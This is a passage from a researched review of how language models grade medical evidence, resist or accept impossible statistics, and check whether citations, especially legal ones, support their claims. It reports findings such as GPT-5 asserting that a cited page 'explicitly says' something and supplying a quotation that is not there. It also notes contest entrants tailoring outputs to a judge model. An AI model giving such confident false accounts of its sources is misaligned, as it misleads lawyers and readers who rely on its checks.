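The rating of observational evidence can rise if the effect is very large or grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

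Suppose four small randomised trials find that a drug prevents migraines. The certainty rating for this evidence starts at high. It drops one level because the patients knew what they were taking and another because the trials had only 150 patients in total, which leaves it at low. Evidence that smoking causes lung cancer is mostly observational, but its rating goes up because the effect is very large and grows with the number of cigarettes smoked.

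Journals can also retract a study after publication for serious error or misconduct, often in a separate notice. As with an overruled opinion, a copy saved earlier won't show the change. A retracted trial can undermine a review that included it. Reading the paper more carefully may not reveal any of this, so a model has to look up the paper's current status.

### Do models reach the same conclusions as reviewers?

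Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, May 2025) compared the conclusions of 24 models with those of reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses evidence on health care. They turned the conclusions of 100 reviews into 284 questions and gave the models the studies behind each conclusion. The models had to answer whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, whether its effect was uncertain, or whether there was too little data.

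DeepSeek V3 did best with 62%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60%. Models did worst when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain, because the models tended to pick a more definite answer. They also agreed with the reviewers less often when the reviewers had rated the evidence low on GRADE. Telling the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not fix this.

Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scientific scepticism. The models' reluctance to answer "uncertain" supports this conclusion, but some of the other evidence is weaker. They report that DeepSeek V3 matched the review 92% of the time when every study agreed with its conclusion and 41% of the time when none did. But they decided whether a study agreed by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone, so the 92% partly reflects how consistently the model answers. And when no single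 study agrees with a review, the reviewers may have found an effect only by pooling the data, so a model could also fail because it lacks statistical skill.

The models also had less information on which to base any scepticism, because the researchers had the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies and supplied abstracts for the rest. Abstracts often leave out the details that reviewers use to judge bias. Without a comparison with experts who saw the same material, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from missing information.

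*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested 22 open models on grading the evidence behind medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Their median accuracy was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activations reached 47%. Tayebi Arasteh takes this as a sign that the activations contain information about evidence strength that doesn't appear in the models' answers.

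This was a poor test of whether models can weigh studies. The models saw only a one-sentence claim, without the study behind it, and a human expert might also struggle to grade that. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of trials, and their grades reflected how a trial's risk of bias compared with others in the database, not a full GRADE assessment. Of the test claims, 49% were graded "low", so always answering "low" would have scored higher than the classifier. The classifier ordered the claims better than chance, but Tayebi Arasteh found that it relied largely on wording and did not carry over to other medical topics or grading systems.

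Neither study tested whether models detect retractions. Tayebi Arasteh removed retraction notices when cleaning the data. The dataset does include 395 once-standard medical practices that later trials overturned, which would be useful for testing whether a model's answers reflect newer evidence.

### When an error looks rigorous

A good reader considers both a source's label and its content. Suppose an agency's figures are right nine times out of ten, so the odds that a new figure is right are 9 to 1. The reader then finds an inconsistency that is 20 times as common in wrong figures as in right ones. The odds fall to 9 to 20, or a probability of about 31%, so the agency's reputation no longer justifies accepting the figure. The reputation still affects the estimate, since the same flaw in a source that is right half the time would leave a probability of only about 5%.

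Schuster and colleagues could not test this combination because their two tables were equally plausible. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) came closer by planting errors that a model could detect from the text. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and two open models (Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think).

Each model read a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers that a company keeps. The researchers varied how one source presented its estimate. In some versions it described a sensible method and gave valid statistics. In others it described the same method but gave impossible ones, such as a 95% confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03% from 2,400 customers. The usual formula for the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval is

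1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 2,400, this gives about 1.7 percentage points, so the interval should run from roughly 73.3 to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the one in the discussion would need about eight million customers.

The researchers measured how far the dissenting source shifted the model's estimate away from the other sources, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model adopted the source's figure). In one case, the other sources averaged about 82% and the dissenting analyst claimed 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the analyst's interval as suspiciously narrow but still estimated 52 to 55%, a shift of more than 0.8.

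On average across the models, impossible statistics increased a source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. When shown the customer claim alone and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the group discussion, the Claude models questioned it in only 15 to 29% of cases, and even then they still endorsed the source about half the time or more.

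A source that described a method unsuited to the question influenced the models little more than one that gave no method. The models therefore used some of the content rather than accepting everything that sounded technical, but they mostly failed to check whether the numbers fitted the method.

Pradhan and Goley also tried warning the models. Their most detailed prompt listed the exact statistical checks to make, which a real user would rarely know in advance. The table shows the pull of a lone dissenting source, calculated from their results:

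| Model | Impossible statistics, no warning | Valid statistics, no warning | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

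The checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics for all six models. The models that lost trust in impossible statistics also lost some in valid ones, but GPT-5.4 lost hardly any, so Pradhan and Goley are too pessimistic in concluding that warnings produce blanket scepticism. The checklist did fail in another way with Qwen and OLMo, which gave the impossible statistics more weight than before.

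These results and Yao and colleagues' filter both suggest that models judge sources better in a separate step than while writing an answer. But when Pradhan and Goley's models reviewed single claims in a separate step, they criticised every valid claim as well, so a tool that discarded whatever they criticised would have discarded the good evidence too.

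## How is a citation's support for a claim measured?

Researchers need to score how well citations support claims before they can tell whether a checking step removes bad citations and keeps good ones. Most split an answer into claims, match each claim to its citations, fetch the sources, find the relevant passages, judge whether those passages support the claim, and combine the judgements into a score. Choices at each step affect the result, so two studies that both report "citation precision" may have measured quite different things.

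Suppose a research tool gives this answer, with letters marking its citations:

> In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear*, the Supreme Court held that the time limit for challenging discriminatory pay ran from the original pay decision (A). Congress amended the statute in 2009, and each new paycheck now restarts the time limit (B, C). The Court later overruled *Ledbetter* (D).

A is the Court's opinion. B is a news report that mentions the 2009 amendment but not what it changed. C is an undated guide for employees that explains the paycheck rule. D is a 2008 article criticising the decision. The last sentence is false, because the Court never overruled *Ledbetter*.

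### Before anyone judges support

Many studies treat each sentence as one claim, but the second sentence above makes two. In an example from *ALiiCE* (2024), one source supported a whole sentence and another supported only part of it. A sentence-level score counted the partial source as redundant, although it was a reasonable citation. Splitting sentences into single facts avoids this but can remove context. For example, a reader who sees only "Each new paycheck restarts the time limit" can't tell which time limit is meant.

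Researchers also have to decide which statements need a citation. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) counted every statement about the outside world as needing one, even "The Pope is Catholic". *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of research agents, left the figures in tables out of its main scores.

Matching claims to citations is harder when a citation comes at the end of a paragraph, since it may cover the whole paragraph or only the last sentence. Liu, Zhang and Liang counted only the citations inside each sentence. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, applied a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. If the writer meant the citation only for the last sentence, this method may mark the earlier ones as unsupported because it checks them against a source the writer didn't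 cite for them.

The source may be behind a paywall, or may have changed or disappeared since the model read it. Some studies also check only part of it. Onweller and colleagues gave their relevance judge at most 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words, which is a small part of a long court opinion. They don't say whether the judge that checked facts had the same limit. ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for scientific research tools, can award half credit when only the source's title is available.

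A short passage from a source is easier to check than a long one. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) uses 100-word passages for this reason. But a short passage from a court ruling may omit the sentence showing that the judge was only repeating one side's argument. Several long passages together can exceed the amount of text a checking program can process.

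### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang defined the two standard scores in 2023. They built on an earlier test of attribution, in which a claim passes if a reader would accept the statement "According to this source, [claim]."

citation recall = claims fully supported by their citations / claims that need support

citation precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*

*N* is the total number of citations, *F* is the number that fully support their claim, and *P* is the number that support part of it. A citation that supports part of a claim counts towards *P* only if all the claim's citations together fully support the claim and none of them does so alone.

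In the *Ledbetter* answer, A fully supports the first sentence, B and C together support the second, and D doesn't support the third. With each sentence as one claim, citation recall is 2/3, or 67%. Citation precision is (1 + 2) / 4, or 75%. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is 71%.

Under this formula, precision can fall even when the evidence improves. If C had also given the date of the amendment, it would have supported the second sentence alone, B would have received no credit, and precision would have fallen to 50%.

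Other studies treat partial support differently. TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives full support 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. As Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, explain, its weighted precision divides the points by the number of citations judged, and its weighted recall divides them by the number of sentences. TREC judges only the first citation in each sentence, to save labour. Onweller and colleagues pass or fail each pair of claim and source separately. The rules give the *Ledbetter* answer three different scores for precision:

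| Scoring rule | Points | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | A, B and C count | 75% |
| TREC | A earns 1, B earns 0.5, D earns 0 | 50% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Only A passes | 25% |

The choice of formula also affects scores in real tests. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same GPT-3.5 Turbo system at 39.5% precision with Gao and colleagues' formula and 72.3% with a revised one.

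Onweller and colleagues tested models such as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but only 39 to 77% of citations passed the fact check. This gap is worrying, though some of the failures may be claims that two sources supported together.

High citation scores don't guarantee a useful answer. Liu, Zhang and Liang had people assess four AI search engines in early 2023 and found an average citation recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5%. The engines with the most precise citations seemed the least helpful, apparently because they copied more closely from web pages. Gao and colleagues found that a program could get almost perfect citation scores by returning the top search result and citing it, so they also scored fluency and correctness.

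Contestants can also tailor answers to a scorer. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes a program that came second of 11 teams in a contest to generate fact-checking articles. The program selected sentences from the sources using the same small Llama model that the organisers used as a judge, and put them into a template beginning "According to". The contest also calculated recall only over sentences with citations, so a team could raise its recall by dropping doubtful ones. Galat and Rizoiu suspect that the winners did this, but haven't tested it.

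### Scoring the checker

Citation recall and precision describe an answer. A checker, whether a person or a program, needs separate scores that describe how well it spots bad citations:

recall = bad citations flagged / all bad citations

precision = bad citations flagged / all citations flagged

false positive rate = good citations flagged / all good citations

D is the only bad citation in the *Ledbetter* answer. A checker that flags B and D has 100% recall, 50% precision and a false positive rate of one in three. The answer's citation precision is 75%, but anyone who trusted the checker would report 50%.

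Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, provide enough data to calculate these scores for GPT-4o. They compared its labels with those of trained human assessors on 6,742 pairs of sentences and cited passages. The figures below treat the assessors as correct:

| GPT-4o as a checker | Bad means "no support" | Bad means "partial" or "no support" |
|---|---|---|
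| Recall | 40% | 73% |
| Precision | 76% | 81% |
| False positive rate | 7% | 26% |

Of the citations that the assessors considered worthless, GPT-4o labelled 44% as partial support and 17% as full support. Treating partial support as a failure catches the 44%, but also flags a quarter of the citations that the assessors fully accepted.

A checker's precision also depends on how common bad citations are. The assessors labelled 35% of these pairs "no support". If only 5% of a law firm's citations gave no support, a checker with the recall and false positive rate in the left column would have a precision of about 24%, meaning that about three in four of its flags would be false alarms.

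### Classifiers, language models and people

An entailment classifier is a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Gao and colleagues used one with 11 billion parameters to automate both citation scores. The classifier takes little effort to run and gives repeatable results, but it outputs only yes or no. They count a citation as irrelevant if it does not support the claim alone and the remaining citations still support the claim without it. This test correctly counts B and C as relevant, since neither is enough without the other. But if the second sentence had cited only B, B would have scored zero despite supporting half the sentence.

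An LLM judge can read longer passages and follow instructions about partial support. Thakur and colleagues report that GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes missed unsupported details at the end of a sentence. It also gave partial credit when a passage only shared a theme with the sentence.

People make different mistakes. One assessor gave "no support" to a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Others accepted claims that the passage didn't contain, perhaps because they already believed them. A new assessor re-read 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the original assessors. When the original assessors had not seen GPT-4o's labels, the new assessor agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessors 31% of the time. This result rests on one person's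 judgement, but it suggests that the table above understates GPT-4o's ability.

Using a second model to settle disagreements may not help much. Llama 3.1 405B mostly agreed with GPT-4o, which could mean that the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both sides kept their label proportions but assigned the labels at random. GPT-4o and the original assessors agreed on 56% of pairs, against 34% expected by chance, so kappa was about 0.33. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o mini reached a kappa of 0.79 to 0.88 on five classification tasks. These higher figures don't show that GPT-4o mini is the better judge of support, because the tasks were different and the study compared it with the majority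 view of three annotators, which removes many individual slips.

Agreement can also be low because people and models judge different claims. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026) compared experts' judgments with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge used in ScholarQA-CS2. When the experts chose which claims to check, they agreed with the judge 53 to 63% of the time on citation recall and about half the time on citation precision. When both assessed the same claims, agreement rose to 69% on recall and 75% on precision. The judge was usually more lenient than the experts, as GPT-4o had been.

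GPT-4o made errors on single citations but ranked the TREC systems in nearly the same order as the assessors did. Such errors partly cancel out over many answers if they affect every system equally, but they can reverse a ranking if they affect some systems more than others. This averaging doesn't help a lawyer who is checking one brief.

Human checking remains expensive. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, each task took an annotator about ten minutes and, at $35 an hour, cost nearly $6.

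### A worked case: citations with quotations

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) used several of these measures together in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*. Their system, FullCite, follows each claim with a document's identifier and an exact quotation from that document. They tested two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on general, biomedical and expert-written questions.

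The researchers compared three ways of getting the quotations. In the first, they only asked the model for them. In the second, they restricted the model's choice of each next word so that it could only copy from the document. In the third, they let the model write freely, then replaced near-quotations with the closest matching text.

Document-level F1 compares the set of documents an answer cites with the set that the dataset lists as correct. If A and B are correct and an answer cites A, C and D, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 40%. Snippet-level F1 makes a similar comparison for the quoted evidence. These are the scores for Qwen3 8B:

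| Dataset | Documents, asked only | Quotations, asked only | Documents, text matched afterwards | Quotations, text matched afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (general) | 34 | 13 | 81 | 62 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 58 | 6 | 49 | 24 |
| ExpertQA (expert-written) | 56 | 6 | 54 | 28 |

The model was much better at naming the right document than at quoting the right evidence. But document-level F1 is a lenient measure because it ignores which claim each citation accompanies. An answer could attach every correct document to the wrong sentence and still score 100%. ASQA questions also came with only 1.6 documents on average, so the model had little opportunity to choose badly.

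Neither score directly measures whether a quotation supports its claim, so Yeginbergen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate support from 1 to 5. They counted 1 and 2 as no support, 3 as partial, and 4 and 5 as full. A score of 2 means it is clear why the model chose the quotation but uncertain whether the quotation supports the claim. A score of 4 means good support, "but not all points from the snippet are addressed in the claim". That is a strange reason to deduct a point, since a source may say more than the claim it supports. If GPT-5.4 instead gave a 4 when the quotation covered only most of the claim, the conversion would count partial support as full.

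The average support ratings were high, even though the quotations often differed from the listed evidence. This is possible because more than one passage may support a claim. The researchers also warn that because models write a claim and its citation together, the two resemble each other whether or not the source proves the claim.

Two of the researchers rated 50 examples to check the judge. Most disagreements were between scores of 1 and 2, and the three-way conversion removes these disagreements. If people and the judge agreed on 80% of the 50 examples, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. All 50 came from Gemma with text matched afterwards, so they are weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy on the other methods.

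The researchers had also removed about 850 questions whose documents gave background without stating the evidence directly. This makes scoring cleaner, but it leaves out indirect support, which lawyers often rely on.

### Why entailment fits law imperfectly

American lawyers use short signals before a citation to show how the source relates to the claim. The *Bluebook*, the standard American citation manual, defines them roughly as follows:

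| Signal | Relation to the claim | Likely result of a plain entailment test |
|---|---|---|
| None | The source states the claim directly | Accepts a good citation |
| *See* | The claim follows from the source, but the source doesn't state it | May reject a good citation if the step requires legal knowledge |
| *Cf.* | The source supports a different claim that is similar enough to help | Usually rejects a good citation |
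| *But see* | The source supports the opposite claim | Rejects a good citation |

A checker therefore has to read the signal before judging the source. A lawyer could properly cite the ginger beer case with *cf.* for the claim that a soup maker is liable. Without a signal, the same citation would suggest that the court had already decided the question.

Accepting any analogy that looks reasonable would let through claims that overstate their source. Lawyers and models can both make this mistake, for instance by changing "a court may consider" to "a court must consider". The phrases differ by only one word, but a strict entailment test is good at catching the difference.

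One approach is to count a case as supporting a sentence if a judge cited it there. A LegalBench task described by Hazy Research, a Stanford group, takes sentences from federal appeals opinions issued after January 2023 and asks whether a given case supports each one. The true pairs come from the opinions, and the false ones pair a sentence with a citation from another sentence. This gives 110 examples without anyone having to judge support separately. But every sentence contains a quotation, which leaves out most arguments by analogy, and a citation taken from an unrelated sentence is often obviously wrong, such as *Miranda* in a case about marriage.

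Support is only part of what makes a legal citation good. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, separately scores whether a source exists, whether the answer represents it faithfully and whether it applies. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction in financial research between a source that supports a claim and the right source to rely on when several conflict. A lawyer in California could cite *Anastasoff* for a claim it supports and still be relying on the wrong source.

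### Support and actual use

A source can support an answer even if the model didn't use it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also influenced what the model wrote. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite any document that agrees, and the reader can't tell the difference from the citation. Wallat and colleagues call citing this way post-rationalisation, and reported it for up to 57% of citations.

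Researchers tested for post-rationalization by copying words from a model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited, then asking the question again. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5 7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

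Khan and Bhuyan also added a control. They measured how often the model cited the altered passage without the planted words, and subtracted:

effect of planting = *P*(cites passage with planted words) − *P*(cites passage without them)

The effect was 14 to 15 percentage points on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9 on a third, and 3 on a set based on other web pages. The control mattered most when the researchers planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited those passages somewhere in its answer 79 to 90% of the time after the planting, but it had cited all of them before, so the high rate isn't evidence that the planted words attracted citations.

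The test shows that a few matching words can determine which source a model cites. It is weaker evidence that the model hadn't used the source it originally cited, because the planted words are also new evidence for the answer, though poor evidence.

Whether the model used a source matters more for judging its research than for checking a finished brief, where a lawyer mainly needs to know whether the opinion supports the sentence. A model that answers from memory and then searches for sources that agree might cite *Anastasoff* accurately and never search for *Hart*.

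## Do models catch legal citations that do not support the proposition?

Models catch nearly every citation to an unrelated case. They miss far more errors when the cited text is about the right subject but doesn't establish the claim. Most models also wrongly flag many good citations. The main evidence comes from two 2026 studies, one by Liu and colleagues at Princeton and one by Verma. Neither tested the strongest models of December 2026.

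### False citations in court filings

A database search would have exposed the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, but filings that cite invented cases have become more common since. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 of them, partly from other people's lists, by both lawyers and people representing themselves. Courts have responded with heavier penalties. In February 2025, a federal court in Indiana wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

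When a lawyer misdescribes a real case, the error is harder to spot. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a federal case in Pennsylvania, the defendant's lawyer filed a brief in May 2025 that relied on *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a 2007 state appeals decision. The lawyer wrote that the *Blackwell* court had emphasised that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. A database search would have confirmed that *Blackwell* exists, but Liu and colleagues report that the decision doesn't discuss how a complaint must identify the defamatory words.

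When a filer doesn't check citations, the other side's lawyers, the judge and the judge's clerks have to. Opposing lawyers who don't check may also lose money. Verma notes that in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court declined to award sanctions payable to the opposing lawyers, who hadn't alerted the court to the fabricated citations and apparently hadn't noticed them until the court raised the matter.

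### Newer chatbots produce more to check

Liu and colleagues tested eight versions of ChatGPT. They took real filings with AI errors and wrote prompts that might have produced them. One prompt asked for an objection on behalf of a woman who said she couldn't afford court fees. The prompts yielded over 8,000 citations, which the researchers checked in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free non-profit database.

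The share of nonexistent or misnamed cases was about five times as high with GPT-5.1 as with the best GPT-4o version, a gap that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.001). All eight versions had been the default in free ChatGPT, so paid models may do better. The count leaves out real cases that don't support the claim, so the true share of bad citations was probably higher.

Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited over 500 times elsewhere, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o version. An obscure case may suit the argument better, but it takes longer to verify because fewer people know it and free databases are less likely to include it.

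### The LePhantomCite test

Liu and colleagues built the LePhantomCite dataset to test whether AI could check legal citations. It has 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which contain an error. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts.

| Type of error | How the researchers produced it | Number |
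|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Cited a series of law reports that doesn't exist | 158 |
| Mismatched name | Swapped in the name or citation number of another real case | 189 |
| Wrong page | Changed the pinpoint to an earlier page of the same opinion | 177 |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two quoted words with synonyms | 167 |
| Misrepresented content | Changed the stated holding, or used a model's false summary of the case | 416 |

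The nonexistent cases are probably easier to catch than citations invented by a chatbot, which usually look normal. For example, "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" refers to a series that does not exist. The misquotations are hard to catch because they keep the meaning. One changed "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions", which a reader could detect only by comparing the quotation with the opinion.

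Misrepresented content is the category closest to a misgrounded citation, but about 60% of it comes from summaries written by models, not from briefs. The other 300 texts in the dataset are summaries of holdings that older models wrote for *Large Legal Fictions*, given only each case's citation and year. Liu and colleagues checked them by hand, accepted 42, and put the other 258 in this category. A model that guesses a holding from a citation may get the whole subject wrong, which is easier to notice than a lawyer's slight overstatement.

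### How the checking agent works

The Princeton checker is an agent, a model that takes up to 30 actions per text and sees the result of each before choosing the next. It can look up a citation number in CourtListener, search that database or the web by keyword, open an opinion, and search inside it. It keeps a record of every citation, quotation and stated holding in the text, marks each one as correct, hallucinated or pending, and updates the record after every action. The researchers also tried an agent without such a record, but it lost track of its own decisions in long runs.

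One brief cited "Evans, 1996 WL 451054". A lookup in CourtListener found nothing, but GPT-5 left the citation pending because the database doesn't cover every Westlaw number. It then searched the web and found a court document with the same number and the name Joy Evans in a University of Michigan archive. GPT-5 marked the citation as real but left its page and content pending because it had not yet read the opinion, which was right given the evidence it had.

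Liu and colleagues have published two sets of results. In the version of May 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that the GPT-5 agent had 82.8% recall and 47.6% precision. The revised version gives 84.4% and 40.8%. It also adds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8 and could search the web and CourtListener. The table shows the percentage of errors that each agent caught:

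| Type of error | GPT-5, May version | GPT-5, revised version | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Mismatched name | 97 | 100 | 84 |
| Wrong page | 18 | 53 | 4 |
| Misquotation | 83 | 95 | 72 |
| Misrepresented content | 84 | 83 | 66 |
| All errors | 83 | 84 | 63 |
| Precision | 48 | 41 | 76 |

The revised figures for GPT-5 are more reliable. The May percentages for each error type imply that the agent caught 255 of 331 errors, or 77%, rather than the stated 82.8%. The formula counts flagged passages, so two flags on the same error probably counted twice. The revised percentages are consistent with the stated total. Claude Code's percentages match the error counts in the May test set, so its results are not strictly comparable with GPT-5's revised results.

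GPT-5 caught more errors than Claude Code but raised more false alarms. Its precision implies about 385 false alarms across the 390 test texts, or roughly one per text, compared with about 65 for Claude Code. The better choice depends on how much time the reader has and how much harm a missed error would do.

Searching helped GPT-5 a great deal. Without tools, it caught 58% of the errors, with 37% precision. The agent repeated a lookup in 40% of its runs, and more than a third of its misses happened because it ran out of actions. Running out of actions would be a serious problem with whole briefs. The median test text had two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000. At the agent's average pace, checking that brief would take more than 4,000 actions.

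### Good citations that the free database lacks

The test set included 132 correct citations that the CourtListener lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them, apparently treating a failed lookup as proof of fabrication. GPT-5 flagged 25%, or 33 citations, and confirmed another 40 in other ways, such as by finding an opinion that cited the same reference.

Liu and colleagues point out that limited access to legal texts restricts checking no matter how capable the model is, but this explains only a small part of GPT-5's false alarms. Even if each of those 33 citations led to three flags, almost 300 of the roughly 385 false alarms would have some other cause.

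Some of the agent's apparent false alarms were real errors. It found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers themselves had made, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659" and "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. The researchers added these to their answer key.

### What happens when the model has the page

Each prompt in Verma's test contained a paragraph with one marked citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation named no page, so the model didn't need to search. The model had to decide whether the citation was "on point" and explain why.

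The paragraphs came from court opinions and Supreme Court briefs. With help from three legal analysts, Verma kept only citations that directly support a statement of law, about 70% of the total. This left out most citations that follow signals such as *see* and *cf.*, where support is looser and a yes-or-no answer is harder to defend.

Verma then altered the citations in three ways. He replaced the case with an unrelated one, replaced it with another case cited shortly before in the same opinion, or kept the case and changed only the page. The table gives the range across 14 model configurations, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

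| | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Caught: unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Caught: another case from the same opinion | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Caught: wrong page of the right case | 37–61% | 52–83% |
| Good citations wrongly flagged | 4–44% | 5–52% |

Topic explains much of this pattern. An unrelated case is usually about a different topic, while another page of the same case often concerns the same dispute and statute. An unrelated case on the same topic could also go undetected. In one brief, Verma replaced *Wesberry v. Sanders*, a decision on courts' power to review congressional districts, with *Bartlett v. Strickland*, a decision on the Voting Rights Act. The model accepted *Bartlett*, although the paragraph quoted words that appear only in *Wesberry*.

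Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 49% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 64% in briefs. When it reasoned at length, it caught 60% and 82%, and its false positive rate fell slightly in both types of document. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest wrong pages in court opinions but had the lowest false positive rate, 4%, so it may be more reluctant than other models to flag citations rather than worse at judging them.

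A citation with a changed page number can still be good, because the new page may also support the claim. Verma therefore asked the three analysts to label 23 citations from each dataset without seeing the intended answers. Their labels matched the intended ones 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. This was a small check, and one analyst matched only 70% of the labels for briefs. The analysts also saw the whole cited document, while the models saw only the page. Still, if a tenth of the altered citations were good, a perfect checker would score about 90% on them, so wrong labels can't explain most of the misses.

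These errors are relatively minor because the case usually supports the claim on another page. A judge who noticed would be annoyed but not misled about the law. The test is useful mainly because the wrong page, like the source in a subtle misgrounded citation, discusses the right subject without establishing the claim.

### Reasons the page does not support

One passage quoted an appeals court's remark that "statements must be analyzed in context", from a case about a Trump casino in Atlantic City. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition among the city's casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation on the grounds that the case "explicitly says" that courts must consider a misrepresentation in its context, and it supplied a quotation that isn't on the page.

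About two-thirds of GPT-5's misses came with an explanation like this. These misses are worse than a bare "yes" because a lawyer who reads that the page "expressly states" the rule has little reason to check.

Verma calls these explanations fabricated, but some may be recalled from other parts of the case. For *Gross v. FBL Financial Services*, GPT-5 wrote that the Supreme Court, on the page in question, required a plaintiff to prove that age was the "but-for" cause of the employer's action. The Court did hold that, but three pages earlier. A model may attribute a famous case's main holding to any page of the case.

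Catching many of these errors takes no legal judgement. Most of the wrong-page citations accompanied a quotation. Among those that GPT-5 missed, 92% had quoted words that were not on the cited page, which an ordinary text search would have shown. In the other 8%, the words were on the page, so GPT-5 may have been right to accept the citation.

### A stricter prompt

Verma then wrote a prompt that told the models to look for any quoted words on the page, to check that the page supports the specific claim rather than just the topic, and not to assert that a page states something unless they could find it there. The prompt also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. These are the percentages for court opinions:

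| Model | Wrong pages caught, basic prompt | Good citations flagged, basic prompt | Wrong pages caught, strict prompt | Good citations flagged, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 35 | 78 | 49 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 12 | 69 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60 | 13 | 73 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 | 8 | 62 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 4 | 52 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 | 12 | 78 | 36 |
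| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 11 | 68 | 14 |

Every model caught more wrong pages but also wrongly flagged more good citations. GPT-5 caught 10.5 percentage points more of the wrong pages even when the passage quoted nothing, so the gain did not come only from matching quotations.

The prompt made Claude Opus 4.6 better at telling good citations from bad. With the prompt, the model caught 15 points more of the wrong pages while flagging only one point more of the good citations. In briefs, the increases were 23 points and less than two. Verma concludes that the prompt made models more sceptical in general without improving this ability, which fairly describes Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false positive rate tripled, but not Claude.

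### Cases that another case distinguished or criticised

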